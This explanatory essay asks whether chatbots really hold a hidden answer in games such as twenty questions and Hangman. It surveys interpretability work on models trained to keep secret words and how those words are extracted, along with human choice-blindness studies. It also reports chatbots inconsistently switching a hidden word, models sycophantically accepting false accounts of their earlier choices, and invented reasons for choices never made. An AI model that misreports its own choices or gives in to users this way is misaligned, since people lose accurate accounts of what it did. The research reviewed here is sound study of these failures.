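| Task | Average lead in tokens | Average lead in the stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| The same, with different wording | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| The same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 |
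| Is one sum greater than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model's preference settled before the verdict in every version, and it predicted what the model would say whether or not that answer was correct. In eight runs of the comparison task, the model settled on a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens before the verdict.

These leads are less impressive than they look, because in the basic template "even" or "odd" comes on the line before the verdict, so anyone reading along would already know the answer. A lead of about four tokens may be little more than the gap between those two lines.

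A strong early leaning is also poor evidence that the model has settled on an answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped each run once one answer had at least 88% of the probability and had been ahead for three tokens in a row. In the three even-sum tasks, the leading answer at that point matched the final verdict only 51% or 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Rules tuned to each task did much better, mostly by waiting until the reply was at least 65% complete.

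Steering had little effect. At the strongest setting, it moved the preference in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but the average shift was only 0.115, compared with an average margin of about 2.58. The favoured answer flipped in 1.6% of cases, and the final verdict never flipped in a small test of complete replies.

These tasks also differ from twenty questions because the model has an answer to compute. The numbers in the prompt determine whether their sum is even.

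*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies something closer to a free choice. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to choose between two tasks. The researchers replaced the activations at the marker that ends the user's message with those from a prompt listing the same tasks in the opposite order. This flipped the model's stated choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases, which suggests that the network often has a choice ready just before the reply begins, and that the reply depends on it. The researchers call the evidence tentative. The model also states its choice straight away, so the network doesn't have to keep an unspoken choice while answering other questions.

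### Planning a rhyme

A rhyming poem requires a model to hold a word for longer before writing it. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found activity representing both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that in a test on 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The Anthropic team found planned words in only about half of the poems.

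This is the clearest case of an unspoken word guiding the text that comes before it. But "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the network may not yet have chosen between them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word, and it must also shape the words in between so that the later word fits. If a network represented "Austin" while processing "The capital of Texas", it would meet the first condition but not the second, because it doesn't need "Austin" to predict that the next word is "is".

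In a very short example, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the largest model analysed in this way, was given "Someone who handles financial records is". It represented "accountant" and used that representation to choose "an" over "a". Turning off the representation made "an" less likely.

The same models did less planning in poetry. A Qwen3 model typically began the second line with little sign of a planned ending, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line as it neared the end. Steering the representation of that sound changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had.

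Maar and colleagues are more optimistic, concluding that this kind of planning is universal, even in the smallest models they tested. They steered 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, at the end of the first line. In one example, steering changed a line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the end of the first line can't by itself show whether a model planned its rhyme. If the model only retrieves the rhyme sound from that point later, changing the sound there will change the rhyme even without planning. Maar and colleagues got better evidence by removing the first line and the final rhyming word, then asking models to complete what was left. All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance, so the words in the second line tended to lead up to it.

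Jacopin looked for a planned rhyme at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the most direct test, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies rather than a refutation of it.

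Model size may explain part of the disagreement. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes at the line break found clear signs of the coming rhyme only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models it tested. Today's leading models may well plan more than any of those tested.

Even a well-planned rhyme needs to stay unspoken for only a few words, because once the model writes "rabbit", the word is in the context. In twenty questions, the model would have to find the same unspoken object again at every turn and check each question against it.

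### Secrets that someone else supplied

Models can keep a word unspoken for a whole conversation if training or the prompt provides it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to each keep a single word secret, such as "gold". The training data included 300 conversations in which the assistant gave hints and the user guessed. Neither the training data nor the later prompts contained the word, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

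To check that the training had worked, the researchers asked each model for hints about a word of its choice. Each model chose its secret word about as reliably as a version without this training did when its prompt named the word.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search for the hidden word in 21 such models. The researchers looked only at the formatting tokens that open each reply. They picked out activity patterns that appeared in the trained model but not in the original when both read the same conversation, then listed the words closest to each pattern. In 17 models, the hidden word was among the top four words for at least one pattern, and in 12 it came first.

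These models meet the definition of commitment, because the word exists before the reveal and guides the hints. But the secret is in the weights, so it is the same in every game, like that of the host who always picks a tortoise. The researchers chose it, and the model had no alternative. For the study of free choices, these models are useful mainly because they show that researchers can find an unspoken word in activations when there is one.

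Searches for a hidden word inside a model need a control, because a method might produce the right word without detecting it in the model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a test in which a model trained to have a secret word is told to picture it silently, then given unrelated tasks such as multiplying 15 by 27. If the method produces the word just as often during the multiplication, its answer is probably a guess.

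A prompt can also supply the secret. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. A reader model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret. It was right 79% of the time for stories by Llama 4 and 78% for stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% for guessing. When the secret was "violin", for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described an elegant stringed instrument.

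Stronger instructions to hide the word often had the opposite effect. When told to avoid anything associated with "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and speeds down a highway. Under these instructions, the reader chose the wrong story more often than the right one for most models, so the word was still affecting the writing.

Holtzman and West also told the models to focus on a second word while writing, as a distraction from the secret. With Llama 4, the reader's accuracy fell to 51% for the real secret but was 71% for the second word. An instruction to focus on a word can therefore influence a whole story that never mentions it.

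However, the prompt named both words, so the model could refer back to them at every step. In one version the models chose the secret words, and these leaked too, but they also had to appear in the prompt before the model wrote the story. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes probes for a concept that the prompt forbids the model to mention, so a probe that finds the concept may be detecting a trace of the prohibition.

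### The search for a free choice

No published study seems to have searched a model's activations for an object the model was free to choose. Luo and colleagues call their method probing, but they and Shkolnikov measured the models' answers, not their activations.

So the work on activations does not change the conclusion from the fork tests. There is strong evidence that models have leanings before they answer, and good evidence that some models plan a few words ahead within a reply. Nobody has shown a network making a free choice and keeping it across turns without writing it down.

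Researchers could test for a hidden choice with the eight animals. They would write several hundred differently worded requests to think of an animal, run the model on each at temperature zero, and record which animal it names. They would then train a probe to predict that animal from the activations at "I have thought of an animal" and test it on new requests. The probe would have to beat a predictor that uses only the text, since a request that mentions the sea might make a whale easy to guess from the wording alone.

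The decisive test would be to copy activations from a game that leads to a salmon into one that leads to a crocodile, then ask "What is it?" in one copy of the second game and "Does it have legs?" in another. If a hidden animal guided the network's replies, the answers should become "a salmon" and "no". If only the first answer changed, the activations would contain a leaning towards naming a salmon, which is much less than a choice. The effect would also have to last through several more questions. Luo and colleagues' models would probably fail, since the target they named kept changing even at temperature zero, but larger models might do better if planning ability keeps improving with size.

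## Ways to give a chatbot a real hidden answer

A chatbot can write its choice down where the guesser can't read it, even if its network can't keep an unspoken choice. Shanahan and colleagues suggested in their footnote that the choice could go in hidden reasoning or in a coded note in the visible chat. Other researchers have since tested or proposed stronger methods.

An ideal method would hide the answer from the guesser, bind the host to it so that the guesser could catch a switch, and make the replies depend on it. In rough order of strength, the options are:

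| Where the answer is | Hidden? | Could the guesser catch a switch? | Do the replies depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded note in the chat | Only if nobody decodes it | Yes, if it has only one reading | Only if the model decodes it |
| Reasoning kept between turns | Usually | No | Often, depending on the model |
| Private notes by the model | Yes | No | Often, depending on the model |
| Value that outside code stores and scores | Yes | No | Yes |
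| The same, with a published hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Training without a record

Developers could also try to train the model to keep a steady target without writing anything down. Luo and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5 14B, using 1,009 recorded dialogues from their number game. The training minimised

L = Σ [α × D(Pₜ ‖ P₁) + β × CEₜ]

Pₜ is the model's distribution over the ten numbers when it is asked for its choice at turn t, and P₁ is the corresponding distribution at the first check. D measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. CEₜ penalizes departures from the recorded replies, and α and β set the weight of each term.

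Training on the first term alone made the named number change less often, but it still changed at least once in 95% of dialogues. Training on both terms gave almost the same result.

The first term rewards a model for keeping its probabilities unchanged, whether or not it has chosen a number. A model that gave every number a probability of 10% throughout the game would get a perfect score on it, even though its own answers, such as that the number is above fifty, should rule some candidates out. This may be part of the reason why the model trained on that term contradicted itself in every dialogue.

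The best that training of this kind could produce is something like the host that counts letters.

### A coded note in the chat

In the animal game, the host could print "tortoise" as UPSUPJTF, shifting each letter forward by one. The note stays in the transcript, so the guesser can decode it at the end to confirm that the animal was always a tortoise. But the guesser can also decode it at the start, because there are only 25 ways to shift the alphabet. When Baldelli and colleagues interrupted ChatGPT's game of Hangman, ChatGPT offered to hide the word with spoiler formatting, which is even weaker because it only covers text until the reader clicks on it.

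A code that is harder to break can make the note useless as a commitment. Suppose the host shifts each letter by a different secret amount and reveals the eight amounts only at the end. The guesser can't read the note during the game, but the host can still switch answers, because UPSUPJTF decodes to "tortoise" with one set of amounts and "elephant" with another. The host also has to remember the amounts, which poses the same problem as remembering the word.

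The replies depend on the coded note only if the model decodes it correctly before each answer. Baldelli and colleagues didn't test coded notes, so their results don't show how often a model would decode one correctly.

### Reasoning kept between turns

Hidden reasoning doesn't need a code, but the software has to keep it and the model has to use it.

The game of Hangman in which Gemini 3 chose GALAXY and then answered as if the word were JUNGLE went wrong at this point. Google's chat product showed a summary of the model's reasoning at each turn.

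After the wrong answer, the user asked whether the word was written down anywhere. The third summary listed SYSTEM, NUMBER and EXPERT as words that would still fit and described the secret as being in "a superposition of possibilities". In its reply, the chatbot called the game "Schrödinger's Hangman".

So the model had picked a word, but one turn later the word had no effect. The summaries don't show whether the software had dropped the earlier reasoning or the model had overlooked it. The word was also poorly hidden, since anyone who opened the first summary could read GALAXY.

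Baldelli and colleagues kept all the hidden reasoning in the context and told the models it was there. The models then passed the fork test in 82% to 98% of Hangman games, compared with 2% to 12% without the reasoning. To pass, a model had to confirm the answer it had revealed and reject four alternatives.

Small differences between these scores mean little. GPT-OSS 120B scored 82% in the main experiment but between 94% and 100% when the researchers reran the test with forks at several points, including the original one. The test also doesn't check the earlier answers. A model that wrote "planet" in its reasoning but told the guesser the word had no N could still pass, as long as it later confirmed "planet" and nothing else. The scores are strong evidence that the record determines which word the model names, but weaker evidence that the record guides every reply.

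#### Which products keep reasoning in late 2026

For developers who build on these models, GPT-5.6 and the current Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while both companies' older models drop it. OpenAI doesn't state a default for its GPT-6.2 models, but it lists when the software discards their earlier reasoning, which implies that they can use it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains that a developer who manages the conversation history has to resend every output item, including the encrypted reasoning, for any of it to carry over.

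Gemini 3's equivalent of a reasoning record is a "thought signature", an encrypted representation of the model's thinking. Google's *Thought Signatures* tells developers to return each signature exactly as they received it, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* says the company's standard programming tools do this automatically. In ordinary chat, the model still replies if a program leaves the signature out, so a developer could lose the model's hidden choice without noticing.

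Anthropic says Claude.ai handles the reasoning records itself, which makes it the clearest case among the companies' own chat products. The developer guides from OpenAI and Google don't establish what ChatGPT and the Gemini app do. ChatGPT Voice, which contradicted itself in all five number games in November 2026, runs on a model called GPT-Live. Kocakir and Ugurdag found that a default GPT-Live session gives the model no private place to store a hidden answer. Unspoken text enters the session only if the application supplies it.

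A chatbot can also lose its reasoning mid-game. OpenAI's software discards the reasoning when a conversation moves to a different family of models. With GPT-6.2, it also discards reasoning if someone has edited the text before it. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request containing such an edit unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. Anthropic introduced this rule to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning and training other models on it.

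A tester can still run a fair fork test under these checks by copying the conversation and adding a different question at the end, because the text before the recorded choice stays the same. Rewording the opening request would remove the record. Apparently no one has published a fork test of GPT-5.6 or the current Claude models, so it is unclear how often they write down an object when asked to think of one.

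### Private notes

Keeping all the reasoning wastes context, because a game needs only one word of it. Baldelli and colleagues found that the full reasoning took up about ten times as much context as a short private notebook, which was usually under 100 tokens.

In their best design, the software runs the model twice in each turn. The first run reads the notebook and replies to the user. The second reads the conversation, the reply and any reasoning from that turn, then updates the notebook. The notebook has sections for plans, facts and current notes. In one game, the facts section contained only the word "puzzle", marked as a secret. The general memory products could not record such a word because nobody had said it.

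They also tried letting the model decide for itself when to update the notebook. The table gives the percentage of games passed when each update replaced the whole notebook:

| Game | Model | All reasoning kept | Notebook, model decides when to update | Notebook, update every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | GPT-OSS 20B | 94% | 50% | 76% |
| Hangman | GPT-OSS 120B | 82% | 72% | 98% |
| Hangman | Qwen3 32B | 94% | 12% | 92% |
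| Hangman | Qwen3 235B | 98% | 78% | 100% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-OSS 20B | 66% | 46% | 70% |
| Diagnosis | GPT-OSS 120B | 54% | 50% | 96% |
| Diagnosis | Qwen3 32B | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Diagnosis | Qwen3 235B | 82% | 26% | 56% |

Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its Hangman games when the software updated the notebook every turn, but only 12% when the model had to decide whether to update it. Giving a model somewhere to write is therefore not enough. How the model edits the notebook also matters, at least for small models. GPT-OSS 20B's pass rate in Hangman fell from 76% to 30% when it had to make precise edits instead of rewriting the whole notebook.

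The diagnosis results are much less even. Qwen3 32B scored between 16% and 20% with each of the three methods that update the notebook every turn, and keeping all its reasoning didn't help either, so a missing record is unlikely to be the main problem. Without a notebook, this model often revealed the illness early, and a private note doesn't prevent that.

A notebook gives the guesser no guarantee that the host will keep the same answer. The second run could replace "puzzle" with "jungle" halfway through the game, and the guesser couldn't tell.

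### A secret in outside code

In Kocakir and Ugurdag's solution, Commit-Score-Reveal, an ordinary program picks the number, stores it and scores the guesses, while the model handles the conversation. The program picks at random, so the secret isn't biased towards numbers the model tends to choose.

Here is how a game of Bulls-and-Cows would go. The guesser asks to play, and the model calls the program. The program draws a five-digit number, say 40917, and a random 128-bit value called a salt. It stores both in a record that nobody can change and that the model can't read. It then computes

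h = SHA-256(salt followed by 40917)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns any input into a 64-character string. The same input always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards or to find two inputs with the same string. The model announces that it has locked in a number and gives the guesser the hash.

The guesser then makes four guesses. As before, + counts digits in the right place and − counts digits that belong elsewhere:

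| Guess | Score from the program |
|---|---|
| 12345 | −2 |
| 67194 | −4 |
| 41970 | +2 −3 |
| 40917 | +5 |

The model passes each guess to the program and reads out the score. In a spoken game, it first repeats the digits in case it misheard them. At the end, the program releases the number and the salt, and the guesser's app computes the hash again. If the result matches the string from the start of the game, the number, 40917, did not change during play.

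The salt keeps the number hidden. Without it, the guesser could hash all 27,216 possible numbers and look for the match. The hash commits the host to one number, so it would expose the evasive host that made games 41% longer in Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulation.

They suggest reading out only the first few characters of the hash in a voice game and showing the rest on screen. The guesser should check the full hash, because if only eight characters counted, a dishonest host could find two different numbers whose hashes start with the same eight after roughly 80,000 attempts, which would take a computer well under a second.

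A match proves only that the number didn't change, not that the program drew it fairly, since a host could always pick a number that people find hard to guess. The model could also misread a score aloud, although the guesser could catch this by rescoring the guesses afterwards. Kocakir and Ugurdag suggest comparing games with and without the protocol in a future study, so its advantages are so far expected from its design rather than measured.

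Gemini had also offered to print a hash when the user challenged it over its missing word. A hash alone wouldn't have been enough. The chatbot would also have needed to keep the word, because it couldn't recover the word from the hash.

In a simpler version, the developer's software puts the secret in an instruction that the user never sees. The model can then answer consistently, but it has to score the guesses itself and might reveal the secret if the user asks cleverly. The user also can't check anything.

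Twenty questions may need a model to judge the answers, because a short program can compare two numbers but can't decide whether a tortoise is "relatively small". One option would be to show the object and each question to a separate run of the model that can return only "yes" or "no". A hash of the object, published before the game, would still prove that the object stayed the same, but the answers would be only as good as the model's judgement.

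### Whose commitment is it?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, a later paper on their three working-memory tests, call written reasoning an "architectural bypass" and compare it to a calculator. Schools still test whether children can add, even though calculators make arithmetic trivial. Similarly, a model that writes its number down has not shown that it can hold a number in mind. People both reason aloud and keep things in a silent working memory.

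One reply is that people can also commit to an answer by writing it down. Someone hosting Hangman may write the word on a slip of paper and check it whenever the other player guesses a letter. We would still say that the host had chosen a word, and the slip counts as a commitment under the definition used so far.

Both sides can be right because they are addressing different questions. Huang and colleagues ask what the network can do, and written reasoning doesn't answer that. The twenty-questions argument is about whether the chatbot has an object. The chatbot includes the software that keeps its text, so an object recorded in that text counts.

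A transformer also can't meet the "bypass" standard when the secret is chosen at random, because the only record of a random choice is in the text. Huang and colleagues suggest testing recurrent networks, which carry an internal state forward as they read. But if the network computes that state deterministically from the text, the state would hold no record of a random choice beyond what the text contains. The designers would have to build randomness into the state itself.

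Some of these methods make it odd to call the commitment the model's own. With retained reasoning, the model produces the word and rereads it at every turn, but under Commit-Score-Reveal, it does not pick the number and sees it only at the end. The system as a whole has a hidden number, and "I have locked a number" is true of that system, but the model contributes only the conversation.

### When the footnote becomes a feature

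In May 2023, the footnote about internal monologues described something a developer could build. Several models now keep their reasoning by default, so the premise that the chatbot has not chosen an object may be true in one game and false in another, depending on what the model wrote and whether the software kept it.

OpenAI gives developers a setting that controls whether the model keeps its reasoning from earlier turns. Suppose GPT-5.6 has written "tortoise" in its reasoning, and the guesser has learned only that the animal has legs and is neither a mammal nor a bird. With the default setting, the model can look up its choice, so regenerating the last reply should produce a tortoise every time. If the developer switches to keeping only the current turn's reasoning, some regenerations may produce a crocodile, even though the weights and the visible conversation are the same. "I have thought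 of an animal" remains true with the default setting, but after the switch the chatbot can no longer access the animal it chose.

A note in the model's reasoning settles less about a character than about a hidden answer. One word is enough to settle on an animal, but a note that a pirate comes from Bristol leaves open whether the pirate can swim, has a brother or tells the truth. The model could write a longer biography there, and each line would settle another fact before the user asked about it.

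## Do people commit as firmly as the argument assumes?

The twenty-questions argument contrasts the chatbot with a person who picks an object, say a giraffe, keeps it in mind and names it at the end. But people don't always keep track of their own choices. In a series of experiments that began in Sweden, participants accepted choices they hadn't made as their own and gave reasons for them. If people can lose track of their choices in this way, they may differ less from the chatbot than the argument assumes.

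### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

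Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including what they said in interviews afterwards, they noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. They did no better with pairs that independent raters had judged less alike. They did better with unlimited time to choose, but still caught at most 27% of the swaps at once.

Raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones. Some explanations of swapped choices fitted only the wrong photograph, such as a mention of dark hair from someone who had chosen a blonde woman. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

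Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. It also surprised the participants who showed it. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

The experiment built on *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. Wu (2026) summarises one of its examples in *Aligning to Illusions*. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead.

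That pattern shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. Swapping the photographs avoids this problem because the experimenter knows what each person chose. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented choice blindness as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's line of research. They said nobody was continuing it, even though Nisbett and Wilson's article was extremely widely cited.

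### Reversed opinions

Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so later studies used moral and political opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a 1-to-9 scale. Some rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies.

The questionnaire had a false strip of paper on its first page. When participants turned the page, the strip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning, while the ratings stayed in place. Someone who had agreed that the government should not monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that it should.

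Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. They corrected about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed controversies on the spot, usually saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People caught more reversals when their original rating was stronger, but they missed 31% even when they had chosen 1 or 9.

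*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar trick, used during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. While each of 113 people answered 12 questions on issues such as petrol tax and nuclear power, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the first. The swap changed about seven answers per person. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted an overall score that put them in the wrong political camp.

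The researchers also report that 48% of these participants were willing to consider changing sides. That includes about 18% who were undecided before the experiment. The more informative figure is the 29% who started with a preferred coalition and either switched to the other one (10%) or became undecided (19%). Voting intentions hardly moved in a comparison group whose answers were unaltered.

An attempted replication in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election had more limited success. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that 56 people interviewed on the street in Buenos Aires noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify. In an online version, about 2,500 people had answers altered and asked to change 45% of them. But nobody in the street study switched candidates. Online, 5% did, compared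 with 3.9% of people whose answers were left alone, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The Argentine participants were also less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they let the altered answers stand. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But at least online, where the program moved every altered answer to just past the middle of the scale, people may simply have felt less sure of moderate answers.

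Party loyalty seems harder to shift than opinions on single issues. Even in Sweden, about half of the participants who resisted the false score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

### Did people really miss the swaps?

People can notice a swap and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The computer showed the wrong photograph in eight of 30 trials, and participants remarked on 56% of these swaps. The researchers then explained the trick and asked everyone to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned (115 of 138).

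Many participants who hadn't mentioned a swap said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Their pupils had also widened more after these swaps than after normal trials, as pupils do when something is surprising.

The results were much weaker with black-and-white photographs of faces, which were closer to those used in 2005. The 23 participants later identified only 20 of 68 unmentioned swaps, or 29%. They also wrongly picked out about 9% of the unaltered pairs, so a few of those 20 may have been lucky guesses. People are bad at remembering unfamiliar faces, and many participants had probably forgotten which face they had chosen.

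The 2005 study included a similar check, but only people who said they had noticed something were asked to pick out the swapped photographs. Grassi and colleagues gave the task to everyone, which makes it easier to identify people who noticed a swap but were reluctant to say so. People may be reluctant when the experimenter is sitting across the table, because complaining about the photograph comes close to accusing the experimenter of cheating. But a good card trick also gives people a reason to doubt their own memory, since photographs don't normally change when someone hands them over. Grassi and colleagues accept that their computer results may not fully apply to face-to-face experiments.

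Another criticism is that the choices didn't matter to the people who made them. The evidence is mixed. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. But in their own experiment, a better chance of winning a prize made no clear difference. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents caught 11% of swaps at once when the choice was relevant to them and 10% when it was less relevant.

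Even small changes to the material can greatly affect how often people notice a swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people caught 34% of the swaps between neutral faces but 18% of those between sad ones. The 13% from the original study is therefore a poor guide to how often people would miss a change to something else, such as an animal's name.

### Do people improvise their opinions?

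In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater argues that the brain makes up answers to questions on the spot, because people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and preferences to consult. The brain draws on memories of earlier thoughts and actions, which in his account is why people stay fairly consistent.

Chater had worked on choice blindness with its discoverers. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) connects it with changes in people's preferences between faces, attitudes to risky choices and political opinions.

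Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, and on Chater's view the comparison fits people too. A person who has never thought about e-mail surveillance may form an opinion when asked and then try to stay consistent with it, which is roughly what the deferring host does with an object. So the survey experiments bear more on the claim about characters than on the claim about hidden objects. If people's opinions are often unsettled until someone asks, a chatbot's unsettled opinions don't by themselves make it very different from a person.

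But the experiments don't establish that people have no settled opinions. Hall and colleagues resist the idea that people who miss a reversal had no real opinion, because it would imply that half of Sweden has no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. People also noticed more reversals when their opinions were strong, as one would expect if they had held some opinions before the survey.

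Chater could reply that people with strong opinions have more past statements to draw on. This reply makes the two views hard to tell apart. Someone whose memories lead to the same answer whenever the question comes up has a dispositional commitment, whether or not the brain constructs that answer afresh.

Chater's view also allows for a human host who has a hidden object in mind. A person who silently thinks "giraffe" can remember that thought and use it to answer the next question, even if their mind improvises everything else.

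### Forgotten, misexplained or never made

When someone gives a false account of a choice, they may have made the choice and forgotten it, made it and explained it wrongly, or never made it. In choice-blindness experiments, participants did make a choice, since the experimenter saw them point to a photograph or mark a scale. They may then have forgotten it, remembered it but kept quiet, or changed their minds when they saw the alternative.

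Wu's own experiment suggests that many people remember more than they report. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies in each of 20 trials. On four trials, the next page showed the other reply, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. Their justification matched the reply they had chosen in 35% of cases and the substitute in 21%. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to classify. Language models first sorted the justifications and a person then checked the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the broad pattern.

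People can also make the opposite mistake. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) report in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through a wrong movement. Recognising a choice as one's own evidently depends on more than remembering what one wanted.

None of these studies tested whether a person who silently picks a giraffe still remembers it several questions later. Johansson and colleagues write that they "do not doubt" that people can form very specific intentions in advance. A giraffe is also much easier to remember than a stranger's face. The host knows that the object matters and has to think of it again to answer each question.

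Some human hosts may say "ready" before choosing an object, then make one up as they answer questions. They would be in the same position as a chatbot that has not chosen. This wouldn't weaken the argument, because its first premise is only about hosts who did choose.

| Case | Was there an earlier choice? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| A person silently picks a giraffe and names it later | Yes | Nothing |
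| A person accepts a swapped photograph | Yes | They forgot the choice, changed their mind or kept quiet |
| A person explains a preference for the right-hand stockings | Yes | They misexplained the choice |
| Gemini writes GALAXY in its reasoning, then answers as if the word were JUNGLE | Yes | The choice no longer affected the answers |
| A transcript-only chatbot draws "tortoise" at the reveal and says it chose it at the start | No | It reported a choice that had never been made |

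The last row applies only if the wording of the conversation had not already determined the animal, so it does not apply to the host that counts letters.

If the user then asks this chatbot why it chose a tortoise, it might reply that it likes animals with shells. That reply may partly explain why "tortoise" was a likely word to draw, but it gives a reason for an earlier choice that never took place. Believing it would be an example of Shkolnikov's deferred commitment.

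A model can report a reason accurately if the reason is in its context. In one of Shkolnikov's controls, the text supplied a secret choice and a reason for it before the game, and the models later gave that reason. People in the stockings experiment had no such record of what had caused their preference, so they had to guess.

### Choice blindness in language models

Wu also ran a version of the experiment on 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot replies, saying which was better and why. The user then calmly said that the model had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. The model's real verdict was still in the context.

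Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times out of 100. The one time it accepted the false statement, it had first called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive" and then praised the same reply as focused, clear and relevant.

Objecting was easy in this test, because the model only had to read its earlier answer. Wu made it harder by having the models give the label of the better reply without an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also got significantly worse, one got better, and six remained almost perfect. Wu concludes that some models rely on superficial text matching. The label was still in the conversation, so a missing record can't explain DeepSeek-R1's errors.

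Some of the errors may come from a tendency to agree with the user. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said the other reply was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median model gave in 91% of the time. A model that gives in this often when openly challenged may also go along when the user calmly misstates its choice, much as some people in Grassi and colleagues' study justified choosing photographs they knew they hadn't chosen.

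Wu misdescribed the models' answers but didn't alter them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) came closer to the card trick by replacing a model's earlier answer with a wrong one before asking the question again. Models tended to stick with their own answer when they could see it, but they changed the substituted answer significantly more often, so they weren't just copying whatever answer appeared in the context.

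A model can catch a substitution of this kind by working out the answer again, but that doesn't help in twenty questions, where a tortoise is no more correct than a salmon. Suppose a model has written only "I will choose a tortoise" in its retained reasoning, and before the first question a tester changes "tortoise" to "salmon" and rebuilds the cache. The context is now identical to that of a game in which the model chose a salmon itself, so the model will compute the same probabilities in both and can't detect the swap. A person who wrote "tortoise" on a slip of paper and later found "salmon" there would still have a memory to compare with the slip, and might either doubt that memory or suspect a trick.

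## Does the picture still fit heavily trained assistants?

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and said little about the effects of reinforcement learning, noting only that it makes a chatbot safer and can make it less creative. But people mostly talk to post-trained assistants, and Marks and colleagues say post-training grew substantially in 2025.

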